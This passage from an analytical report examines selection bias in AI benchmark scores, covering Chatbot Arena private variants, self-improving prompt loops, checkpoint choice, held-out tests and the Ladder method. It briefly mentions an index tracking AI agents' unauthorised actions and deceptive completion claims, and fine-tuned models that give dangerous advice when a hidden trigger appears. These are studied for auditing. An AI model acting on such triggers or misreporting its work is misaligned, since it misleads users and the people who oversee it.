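| Bound for 173 models | 5.8 |
| Bound for the 13 models in the leading tier | 4.1 |
| Exact average for 13 equally good models with independent normal noise | 3.0 |
| The same with a correlation of 0.5 between models | 2.1 |
| Bootstrap estimate for first place | 1.1 |

Most of the 173 models are too weak to win, but the bound includes them all. Replacing 173 with 13 helps explain the gap but would not be a valid correction, because the 13 were chosen using the same scores. The correlation of 0.5 is the typical value Wang found between models on shared tests.

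The last drop, from 2.1 to 1.1 points, probably has two causes. The 13 leading models are unlikely to be equally good, which makes the true bias smaller, and the default bootstrap tends to underestimate the bias among nearly tied models. When Xu and colleagues drew only 12 tasks at a time, their estimate for first place rose to 1.91 points.

The simulation is a fairer test of the bound because its true bias is known. That bias was 1.41 points, while the bound for 173 models and the simulation's 472 tasks is about 6.0. So the bound can be about four times the true bias when the pool is large and the models are very unequal. A developer who used the bound to correct the top score among 20 similar checkpoints would overcorrect much less, since most of the checkpoints have a real chance of getting that score.

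The bootstrap also omits models that were tested but never submitted, because it can only resample those in the table. If a developer tested 30 versions and submitted the best one, the estimate leaves out the other 29. The maximal inequality can include them if we know how many there were.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, developers could test unreleased models under invented names and see the results privately. The public ranking listed only the models they released. This is closer to a release decision than SWE-bench Verified is, because one developer compares several versions of its own model and then publishes one.

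Arena scores come from votes between pairs of anonymous models. The site assumes that each model has a strength θ and that model i beats model j with probability θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ), a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model. It then converts strength to points:

score = 1000 + (400/ln 10) × ln θ

A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, while a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of votes. For evenly matched models, the standard error of the lead is about 347/√n points after n votes between them, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

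Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 of these contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 private models that Meta entered before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that process images. They also identified ten from Google. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so their data do not show how much Meta gained or whether it released its top scorer. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, and they disclose this in the paper.

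They estimated the possible gain by simulation, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. A summary of the findings gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points for 20 variants.

Most of such a gain would be real. Suppose each of the 20 variants has 3,000 votes, so that the noise is 6.3 points. For the top score to be 50 points above average, the variants' true scores must have a standard deviation of about 26 points. By the earlier formula, the winner would then be about 47 points better than the average variant, as judged by Arena's voters, and about three points of its lead would be luck.

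The appendix also covers identical variants, for which the whole gain is luck. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, it reports an expected gain of 17.7 points, calculated as σ√(2 ln N). However, this formula gives an upper limit on the expected gain. The exact average for independent normal noise is 14.3 points.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small field test in March 2025, submitting the same checkpoint of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under two names without telling the operator. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The reported margins of error were about ±21 points, so the two intervals mostly overlap. If they are 95% intervals, two copies of one model would differ by at least 17 points in about a quarter of such tests.

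The field test therefore shows ordinary noise, and a single pair can't measure the average gain from selection. But with margins this wide, a developer who submits two identical copies and publishes the better score gains about six points on average from noise alone.

In another test, two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so luck alone is a less likely explanation.

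### The operator's reply

LMArena, the company that ran the site and is now called Arena, rejected much of the criticism. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that helping developers find a truly better variant is part of a benchmark's purpose. The calculation above supports LMArena on this point, since real differences would account for nearly all of a 50-point gain.

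LMArena's own simulation found a bias from luck of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which LMArena called minimal. The normal calculation gives a similar figure of 14.3 points, so the two sides roughly agree about the size of the bias. They disagree more about fairness. Singh and colleagues show in another simulation that a developer with weaker models on average can outrank a stronger competitor by testing many variants while the competitor submits only one. The published variant may deserve its place, but the ranking is weak evidence of which developer's models are generally better.

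According to LMArena, selection bias "quickly goes to zero" because people keep voting after a model's release. The new votes are indeed free of selection bias, but how quickly the bias in the score fades depends on what happens to the old votes. If the score pools all votes and behaves roughly like an average, the remaining bias is

original bias × old votes / (old votes + fresh votes)

If a score has an 11-point bias from 3,000 old votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes would reduce the bias to 6.6 points, and reducing it to 1.1 points would take 27,000 fresh votes. Dropping the old votes would remove the bias immediately, but the score would be noisier at first. Arena has dropped older votes at least once. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026, without a stated reason, it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four rankings to votes cast from 1 July onwards.

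The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. LMArena pointed to rules published in March 2024 by LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the site. The rules limited the public ranking to models that outsiders could use. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, revised in mid-2025, includes that statement.

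LMArena's reply also included a plan to mark a released model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The mark would stay until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's September 2025 rule is broader and gives every model tested anonymously and later released a "preliminary" score until it has "enough fresh votes", but Arena does not specify how many are enough.

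Arena's policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues asked for permanent publication of every result and a public limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal, so readers still can't tell how many variants developers tested for a place on the ranking.

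Readers who don't know how many variants were tested can still allow for selection bias, because the bound on it grows slowly with the number of variants. With 3,000 votes per variant, the bound is 9.4 points for three variants, 16.3 for 27 and 19.2 for 100. A reader who assumes 100 variants when there were 27 subtracts only about three points more than necessary.

Arena now also publishes a rank spread, the range of ranks a model could hold given every model's confidence interval. The spread shows when models are too close to rank with confidence but, like any ordinary error bar, does not correct for selection bias.

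Fresh votes cannot help if the tested model differs from the released one. In April 2025 the operator said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then added the publicly available version as a separate entry. When a model appears on the ranking shortly before its release, Arena's current policy requires the developer to confirm in writing that the ranked and released versions are identical.

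A developer choosing a checkpoint for safety can use the same remedy, fresh data on the exact system it will release, but needs to collect those data before release. Arena collects its fresh votes after the public launch, when a wrong score mainly damages the ranking's credibility. If a developer waited that long, an unsafe system could already have harmed users.

### From ability scores to safety scores

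An adjustment of 0.9 percentage points raises the estimated failure rate of SWE-bench Verified's leaders only from 20.8% to 21.7%, but the same adjustment would raise a 3% failure rate on a safety test to 3.9%, an increase of almost a third.

Tau2 Telecom's top score, 98.2%, is the closest in the table to a typical safety score. The ordinary adjustment is only 0.18 points, because one model leads clearly. But the 114 tasks fall into three types of customer problem, and results on tasks of the same type may be correlated. When Xu and colleagues allowed for this, the adjustment grew to 1.05 points, which would raise the leader's failure rate from about 1.8% to 2.8%. Three groups are too few for a reliable estimate, and Xu and colleagues treat the result only as a check on their assumptions. On SWE-bench Verified, grouping tasks by software project hardly changed the adjustment. A developer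 whose safety test has a few broad types of harmful request should therefore run this check instead of assuming that the items are independent.

Some public rankings now measure safety directly. Arena launched an Alignment Index in October 2026. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the index tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion by AI agents. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compares 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty and resistance to manipulation.

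If the 904 scenarios are spread evenly, each of the 37 behaviours has only about 24. A score for one behaviour is then about six times as noisy as the overall score, and the bound on the optimism in the winner's score is also about six times as large. A developer who advertises first place for a single behaviour can also choose which of the 37 rankings to cite, which adds another round of selection.

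*Pressure Reveals Character* also reports a general factor: models that do well on some behaviours tend to do well on others. Luck in separate sets of scenarios would not produce this pattern, so it suggests that the models really differ. If they do, selection would inflate the top model's overall score less. But an AI judge scored the answers, and a judge that was consistently lenient towards certain models could produce the same pattern.

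## Experiments that choose a winner and score it again

Researchers can choose a winner on one set of items and then score it on items that had no part in the choice. The second score is unbiased, so the average drop from the first score to the second measures how much luck inflated the first. This is more direct than re-analysing a ranking, which only estimates the inflation. The most detailed experiment of this kind concerns language models that rewrite their own instructions. Smaller experiments concern the choice of checkpoints in safety and security research.

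### A loop that keeps whatever scores better

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied loops that start from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each generation, a language model sees the current instruction and four items it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The loop scores all four on a selection set, which stays the same for all 20 generations. The best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher.

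The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). All three are scored on accuracy, not safety. Most of the loops used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Hu and Tang also scored the final instruction on 600 held-out items. The gap is its score on the selection set minus its accuracy on the held-out items.

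Hu and Tang first did an exploratory round with only three runs per configuration. They took the examples of mistakes from the selection set, so a larger set gave the model better information as well as a more precise score. For the main study, they wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the first run (pre-registration), used eight new random seeds per configuration, and drew the mistakes from a separate pool. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of the 336 had finished.

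| Task and model size | Gap with 16 items, in points | Gap with 256 items | Held-out gain with 16 items | Held-out gain with 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. A larger selection set led to clearly better instructions on TREC but not on the other two tasks, where no loop configuration gained much.

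Using 16 times as many items makes σ four times smaller. According to the earlier formula, e_N σ²/√(s² + σ²), the luck in a winner's lead then falls by a factor between four and 16, depending on how much the candidates really differ. The gap fell by a factor of four on GSM8K, five on Banking77 and about 12 on TREC. These ratios are rough because the gaps with 256 items are small.

The maximal inequality is much less informative here, because each generation's candidates depend on earlier scores. Russo and Zou's rule is to count every candidate the loop could have selected. Each generation has five possible outcomes (one of four rewrites wins, or none does), so 20 generations could produce any of 5^20 instructions, about 95 trillion. With Hoeffding's σ, the bound is 100 points for 16 items and 25 points for 256. If the 80 rewrites had been fixed in advance, the bounds would be 37 and 9 points.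 The measured gaps are well below even these, probably because most rewrites were too poor to win and all were scored on the same items.

### Where the model of luck and real gain was right

Hu and Tang's model divides a winner's lead into real gain and luck in the way derived earlier, with one addition. The loop compares every rewrite with the current instruction, so

measured gain = real gain + shared error + own error

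The loop subtracts the current instruction's score from the scores of all four rewrites, so the four measured gains share any error in that score. On average, the best of the four overstates its gain by the luck from the earlier formula plus the average shared error, which is zero on a fresh selection set. In that formula, σ now covers only each rewrite's own error, and s is the spread of real gains.

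The loop also rejects a winner that does not beat the current instruction, which adds bias even when there is only one rewrite. Suppose a rewrite is truly one standard error worse than the current instruction. Its measured gain is right on average, but the loop keeps it only when noise makes it look better, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. This matters because most rewrites did harm. When Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items, only 4% to 39% of those written after the first generation were improvements, depending on the setting.

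They first tested the model on these fully scored runs. They split the 600 items at random into a small selection set and a remainder, picked each generation's best rewrite on the small set, and measured its lead over the generation's average on both parts. With 16 items in the selection set, only 1% to 51% of the lead was real, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and several set sizes, the model's prediction of this share was off by six percentage points on average, though it used estimates from the same data.

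The second test used ordinary loops and took the spread of real gains from separate earlier runs. The table shows how far the measured gains of the accepted changes exceeded their real gains, in points.

| Selection items | First generation, observed | First generation, predicted | Changes to an earlier winner, observed | Changes to an earlier winner, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
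| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

For the first generation, the average predicted and observed values agree well at 16 and 64 items, but predictions for single settings can be far off. With 16 items, the model predicted 5.9 points on TREC for the smaller model, where the observed value was 1.9, and 7.0 on Banking77, where it was 12.9. Each of those figures comes from only four to six changes, and Hu and Tang claim agreement only on average.

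When the current instruction had itself won an earlier round, the overstatement was only about half the predicted value. Hu and Tang suggest a mechanism they call lock-in. Suppose the current instruction is right on 60% of all items but scores 75% on the selection set by luck. A rewrite that is right on 65% of all items and doesn't share this luck will score ten points lower on that set, so the loop will probably reject it. The earlier luck therefore makes the loop less likely to accept a rewrite that only scored well by chance, but also more likely to reject a real improvement. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

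Each later change overstated its gain by less, but the errors added up. With 16 items, the current instruction's inflation exceeded the starting instruction's by an average of 7.6 points over the first three generations and 13.6 over the last ten.

Drawing a new selection set for every generation would prevent lock-in. Hu and Tang tried this in one exploratory setting, TREC with 64 items, with three runs using new sets and three without. With new sets, the loops accepted 33 changes rather than 16, but the final instruction gained only 14.4 points rather than 21.3. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but the result is plausible because when most rewrites are harmful, every fresh comparison gives a bad one another chance to be accepted by luck.

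### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Hu and Tang tested three rules that demanded stronger evidence before accepting a change, which should help if luck lets harmful changes through. The first required a statistically significant win in McNemar's test, which uses only the items where two instructions get different results. Under the second, they chose the best rewrite on half of the selection set and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Under the third, a Bayesian rule, they shrank each measured gain using results from earlier runs and accepted a change only if the shrunken gain was still positive.

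None of these rules produced better final instructions than the simple rule of keeping whatever scores higher. With 16 items, McNemar's test accepted three changes in 32 runs, compared with 69 under the simple rule, and its final instructions were 7 and 12 points worse on TREC. The Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below the simple rule (standard error 1.1), and the two-halves rule ended 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). The study could only detect an average improvement of about three points or more from the Bayesian rule, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

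The two-halves rule filtered out harmful changes. Held-out accuracy fell after 19 of the 69 changes that the simple rule accepted (28%), but after only five of the 31 that the two-halves rule accepted (16%). Yang and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they tested updates on fresh questions. But the two-halves rule also accepted fewer harmless changes, 26 instead of 50, and the loops lost the gains that the additional changes would have brought.

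The stricter rules did better on single decisions with fresh items. In that exploratory analysis, with 16 items, the average decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points under the simple rule and raised it by 0.28 points under the Bayesian rule. Choosing once among finished checkpoints is more like making a single decision than running a 20-generation loop, so the stricter rules' poor results over whole runs are not strong evidence against a strict release bar.

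### Two widely used prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang also tested two existing tools that improve prompts automatically. GEPA uses a language model to analyze failures and rewrite the instruction, then returns the version that scored best on a validation set it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 generates a set of candidate instructions (16 in this experiment), then searches among them using validation scores. Hu and Tang ran each configuration five times, with the newer Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and a larger model writing the instructions.

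| Tool and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The GEPA rows compare runs with the same budget of 2,250 scored answers. That budget produced 91 candidates on average with 16 validation items, compared with nine with 256. The smaller set therefore had noisier scores and more candidates to choose from, and its reported gain on TREC was 26.5 points too high. GEPA's real gains were no better with the larger set, apparently because the extra search with the smaller set made up for the less reliable choice. MIPROv2 had nearly the same candidates with either set, and the larger set doubled its real gain on TREC.

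The problem was worse when there was little left to improve. When runs with 16 items started from a good program that GEPA had already found, the reported further gains were 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. When Qwen3.5-4B refined a competent instruction in the basic loop, also with 16 items, the reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. The results in GEPA's own paper come from separate test sets, so these figures don't undermine them.

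The model from the basic loop predicted how GEPA's overstatement varied with the number of items and candidates, but its predictions were too low. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value. The model assumes that the candidates exist before selection starts, whereas GEPA builds new candidates from ones that have already done well on the same validation items. For MIPROv2 on TREC with 16 items, the model predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, but the observed value was 5.5. With so few items, several instructions often tied for the best score, which a model with normal noise doesn't allow for.

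### An audit with 64 unused items

The simplest remedy Hu and Tang tested is to check the loop's result afterwards, without changing the loop itself. They scored the starting instruction and the one in use after 19 generations on items that the loop had never used for selection. With 64 items, this audit takes 128 extra answers, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items uses on its candidates. The table compares the audit with other estimates of the gain in 151 runs that used 16 selection items.

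| Estimate of the gain | Extra answers | Average error, in points | Root-mean-square error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection set alone | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection set with shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The 64-item audit removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about six points, almost as much as the average real gain of 6.2. An audit of this size can expose a false claim of a 25-point improvement, but Hu and Tang estimate that establishing a real improvement of three points would take a few hundred items.

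Shrinkage needs no extra answers and also removed most of the average bias, but only because errors in different settings cancelled out. Under the simple rule, its average error within a single setting ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage works from differences between candidates, so it can't detect an error that all of them share after many rounds on the same items.

For safety scores near 95%, a 64-item audit could be less accurate than the biased score it replaces. In the 20-checkpoint example, the winner's score is about two points too high, and its root-mean-square error is 2.1 points. A fresh score from 64 items has no bias but a standard error of 2.7 points. The audit needs about 110 items to match the original score's accuracy.

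### Choosing a checkpoint

Checkpoint selection usually involves fewer candidates and a single round of choice, so the bias can be much smaller. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained adapters, small add-ons that make a language model describe behaviour it learned in fine-tuning, such as giving dangerous advice only when a prompt mentions the sea. For each behaviour, they saved eight checkpoints of the adapter and asked each 100 questions. They counted a question as a hit if at least one of five answers named the behaviour.

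Choosing a checkpoint on the same questions used to calculate its published hit rate could inflate that rate. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński split the questions into random halves 200 times, chose the best checkpoint on one half and scored it on the other. The average held-out hit rate was within 0.003 of the published rate for every behaviour. If eight equally good checkpoints had independent errors, the highest measured hit rate would be about 0.07 too high.

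This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a checkpoint that wins in nearly every split must have an average held-out rate close to its rate on all 100 questions. Each question falls into the held-out half about equally often. The check does suggest that the choice was stable, since the published checkpoint won most often for six of the seven behaviours tested. For the seventh, Kutsyk and Zieliński published a checkpoint for its more general descriptions, although it rarely won.

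Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained a classifier to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. They saved 12 checkpoints during the main phase of training. The main text mentions only validation data as the basis for choosing one, but an appendix calls the original choice "test-driven". The appendix therefore compares the test scores of the checkpoint that did best on validation data and the one that did best on test data.

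The measure is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful items caught. The difference was zero on ordinary jailbreaks, 0.001 on disguised ones and at most 0.019 across six tests. The jailbreak test has 5,924 items, so a large difference would be surprising. At an accuracy of 96%, the standard error is 0.25 percentage points, and even choosing the top scorer among 12 equally good, independent checkpoints would inflate its accuracy by only 0.4 points.

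The largest difference, 0.019, came from a test of toxic language and may not be due to luck. The last phase of training focused on jailbreaks, and the classifier gradually lost some of what it had learned about toxicity. The checkpoint chosen on validation data came late in training, so an earlier one could really have been better at recognising toxic language. Comparing two checkpoints on the same test data can't separate a real difference like this from selection bias.

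In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) found a much larger effect in intrusion detectors, programs that search records of computer activity for signs of an attack. Four of the nine published detectors they audited used test labels to choose a checkpoint, a threshold or a set of models. To measure the effect of choosing checkpoints this way, they trained 40 models in each of four configurations and saved seven checkpoints per model. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a detector finds more attack campaigns with fewer false alarms.

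| Detector and dataset | Checkpoint chosen on test labels | Last checkpoint | Checkpoint that suits the other 39 models best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.280 | 0.257 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.179 | 0.217 |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.274 | 0.311 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Choosing checkpoints on test labels raised the average score by 0.16 to 0.33, though the better detector on each dataset stayed the same. The last column is a check on whether training went on too long. If it had, an earlier checkpoint would have been better for most models, and the results of the other 39 models would have identified it. They did not, so most of the increase came from picking a different checkpoint for each model. Some of those checkpoints may really be better at finding these particular attacks, and only testing on new attacks could show how much of the increase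 was luck. Across a wider set of 30 configurations, the median increase was only 0.032.

Shuffling the labels is one way to isolate luck, because it removes any real signal. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) did this in a study of detectors for unusual graphs. On one benchmark, choosing and reporting on the same graphs gave a score 3.64 points higher than choosing on separate labelled graphs. Selection raised the score even more when the labels were shuffled.

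### Why the gaps differ so much

The size of the increase depends little on the number of candidates and far more on the number of items that determine the score. Moon and colleagues had only seven checkpoints per model and found increases of up to 0.33, while Majhi and colleagues had 12 and found almost none. The CADETS data contain 357,173 scored objects, but only 46 are labeled as attacks, and the score depends heavily on where those 46 appear in the detector's ranking. On the jailbreak test, more than half of the 5,924 items are attacks. A safety test that counts only a few severe failures resembles the CADETS data, however many ordinary items it contains.

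Correlation between candidates also helps explain the smaller gaps, since neighbouring checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same items. The rewrites in Hu and Tang's loops also resembled one another more than they resembled the current instruction. This similarity reduced the role of luck in choosing among the four, but didn't protect later generations from the shared error.

The loops and GEPA also reused their selection items to decide what to try next, whereas picking a checkpoint from a finished run is a single selection from a fixed list.

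### The missing experiment on safety scores

None of these experiments chose a language model by its safety score and then scored it again on new items. A brief search of preprints from December 2025 onwards found no such experiment, but the search was too limited to show that none exists. The closest case, the work on hidden behaviour, selected an auditing tool by how often it named the behaviour.

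A developer who keeps item-by-item results could run the experiment without new tests by splitting the items into random halves, as Kutsyk and Zieliński did. With 20 checkpoints that are equally safe at 95%, 400 shared items and independent errors, the winner's score would drop by an average of 2.9 points from the half used to choose it to the other half. With a correlation of 0.8 between checkpoints, the drop would be 1.3 points. All the splits use the same 400 items, so one pool gives only a noisy measurement, and a reliable average would need results from several pools.

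## Whether a held-out evaluation removes the bias

A held-out evaluation removes selection bias if the developer chooses the winner before scoring it on new items. The new score is still noisy and reflects the judge's mistakes, but the choice of winner no longer pushes it upwards. The bias returns if the held-out results influence which candidate the developer releases.

### Why the new score is unbiased

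Let W be the candidate the developer chose, by any method and from any data. The developer then draws new items independently of everything that influenced the choice, and scores W on them. If W happens to be candidate i, the new items are still ordinary draws from the same source, because they have no connection with i's victory. So

E[new score of W | W = i] = truth of i

The error in the new score therefore averages zero for each possible winner. Averaging over winners, with qᵢ for the probability that candidate i wins, gives

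E[new score of W − truth of W] = Σ qᵢ × 0 = 0

This argument fails for the original score, because the original items helped to decide that i won.

The proof uses neither N nor σ, so it holds whether the developer picked from 20 checkpoints or spent months reading failures and patching them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that independence also makes an ordinary confidence interval valid again.

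In the running example, a developer should expect the winner's score to drop from about 97% to 95% on 400 new items. This drop does not indicate that the model has changed. Pooling the original and new items would give a score of about 96% and bring back half of the bias.

A developer can easily lose independence by accident. In the earlier test, 40 harmful requests are each reworded ten ways, and the checkpoints always treat the ten versions alike. If the developer splits the 400 items at random, nearly every request has versions in both halves, and the two halves' scores have a correlation of about 0.82. Roughly four fifths of the winner's luck carries over to the half meant to be held out. Keeping all ten versions of a request in the same half solves the problem.

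### New items or a split

Scoring the winner on 400 new items gives an estimate with no selection bias and a standard error of 1.09 points. The original test took 20 × 400 = 8,000 responses, so another 400 add 5%. Writing 400 new items may cost much more than running them.

A developer without new items can split the original 400, choosing a checkpoint on 200 and scoring it on the other 200. This score is also unbiased, but it has a standard error of 1.54 points, and the choice is less reliable because it uses half the data. The less reliable choice reduces the winner's true safety, on average, only if the checkpoints differ in safety.

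The best division depends on whether items or responses are limited. The table compares a limit of 400 items with a limit of 8,400 responses, using the pool with a one-point spread. The last column is the winner's average true safety minus 1.645 standard errors, which is the average 95% lower confidence bound a developer could report.

| Limit | Items for choosing | Items for the final score | Winner's average true safety | Standard error, in points | Average lower limit |
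|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 items | 100 | 300 | 95.8% | 1.26 | 93.7% |
| 400 items | 200 | 200 | 96.0% | 1.54 | 93.5% |
| 400 items | 300 | 100 | 96.2% | 2.18 | 92.6% |
| 8,400 responses | 200 | 4,400 | 96.0% | 0.33 | 95.5% |
| 8,400 responses | 300 | 2,400 | 96.2% | 0.44 | 95.4% |
| 8,400 responses | 400 | 400 | 96.3% | 1.09 | 94.5% |

With only 400 items, the lower limit is highest when about a quarter of them are used to choose the checkpoint. If the number of responses is limited but new items are easy to get, each item removed from the selection set frees 20 responses for the final test. Choosing on 300 items instead of 400 then lowers average safety by 0.1 points but cuts the standard error by more than half. A developer who cares more about finding the safest checkpoint than about proving its safety would use more items for choosing.

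### Choosing again on the held-out set

If the developer scores all 20 checkpoints on the held-out set and reports the best result, it is using that set for selection too. With 400 items, equally safe checkpoints and independent errors, the reported score is again two points too high on average. If the developer instead tests only the five checkpoints that scored best on the original items, and reports the best of those five new results, the overstatement falls to 1.3 points.

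Testing candidates one at a time has a similar effect, even if each gets its own new items. Suppose the developer tests the favourite, and if it fails the 96% bar, tests the next one. A checkpoint that is truly safe on 95% of items passes a 400-item test with probability 0.2145. With k independent attempts, the chance that at least one such checkpoint passes is

1 − (1 − 0.2145)^k

| Attempts (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
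|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a 95% checkpoint passes | 21% | 38% | 52% | 70% | 91% | 99% |

By the third attempt, an unsafe release is more likely than not. The same figures apply to a developer who keeps retesting one checkpoint on new held-out sets until it passes. Each score is unbiased when the developer obtains it, but the developer publishes only the one that passed.

As with repeated rounds of training, the release rule can allow for this by dividing δ among the attempts, even if the developer does not know how many there will be. The first attempt gets δ/2, the second δ/4, and so on, so the total never exceeds δ. For a 96% bar, 400 items and δ = 0.05, a developer who commits to a single attempt needs a score of 98.4%. If δ is divided, the required score is 98.7% on the first attempt, 98.9% on the second and 99.5% on the fifth.

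### When earlier results shape later candidates

The developer may also reuse one held-out set and let each result guide the next candidate. This adaptive reuse can bias the scores far more than picking the best from a fixed list of candidates.

Dwork and colleagues used random data to show that a held-out set can overstate a classifier's accuracy if it was also used to select the classifier's attributes. They gave a simulated analyst 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no rule could predict the labels better than chance. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the largest correlations in the training set. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

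Accuracy measured on 10,000 examples has a standard error of half a point. Even for the best of 10,000 classifiers fixed in advance, the maximal inequality limits the average overstatement to 2.1 points. The analyst's overstatement reached 13 points because the analyst combined many small chance gains. A developer could repeat this mistake by testing hundreds of small changes to the training data, keeping those that seem to help on the held-out safety items, and then scoring the combined model on the same items.

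The number of candidates to count depends on how much the developer learns from each test. Suppose the developer learns only whether a candidate passed, and stops at the first pass. A second test happens only if the first candidate failed, so the developer's plan leads to one possible second candidate, one possible third, and so on. Twenty rounds involve 20 possible candidates, as if the developer had listed them in advance. The union bound then holds with N = 20, even if each candidate is a response to the last failure and all the tests use the same items. This holds only if the developer doesn't see the scores or the failed items.

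If the developer sees exact scores, each round can lead to thousands of different next candidates. The table shows how this affects the release rule for a 96% bar, 2,850 held-out items, 20 rounds and δ = 0.05. In the third row, the developer sees a score in whole percentage points. This score starts at 90% and changes only when a candidate beats the previous best by more than a point.

| What the developer learns after each test | Possible candidates | Margin, in standard errors | Required score |
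|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 3.5 | 97.3% |
| Only that the candidate failed | 20 | 3.5 | 97.3% |
| A rounded score, only when it rises | 55 million | 6.5 | 98.4% |
| The exact score | over 10^65 | 17.6 | none is high enough |

The figures hold even if a developer exploits every result in the worst possible way, so ordinary reuse should do less harm. In the last row, this argument can no longer guarantee anything about the exact scores, though some of them may still be accurate.

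### The Ladder

The third row of the table follows the Ladder, a method Blum and Hardt (2015) designed for machine-learning competitions, where hundreds of people submit predictions, see their scores on a public ranking and try again. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) bases the method on what it calls the leaderboard principle, that a researcher only cares whether a model beats the previous best.

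Written for safety scores, the method is:

1. Set a step size η, such as one point, and a starting value for the published best score.
2. Score each new candidate on the held-out set without revealing the result.
3. If the score beats the published best by more than η, round it to a multiple of η and publish it.
4. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

The published score can rise at most 1/η times, so the whole history of a competition fits into a short description that lists when the rises happened and what the new values were. Blum and Hardt show that k submissions can produce at most 2^B different candidates, where

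B = (1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η)

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for each of these candidates, and a union bound extends that limit to all of them at once. With a suitable step size, the published best score differs from the true best by at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the competitors use. If the organiser publishes every score, the worst-case error grows with √k. No method can guarantee an error below about √(log(k)/n), even when the candidates are fixed in advance.

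With this protection, the worst-case error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of test items. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times for an ordinary test. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the rate to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness, so halving the error takes between five and six times as many.

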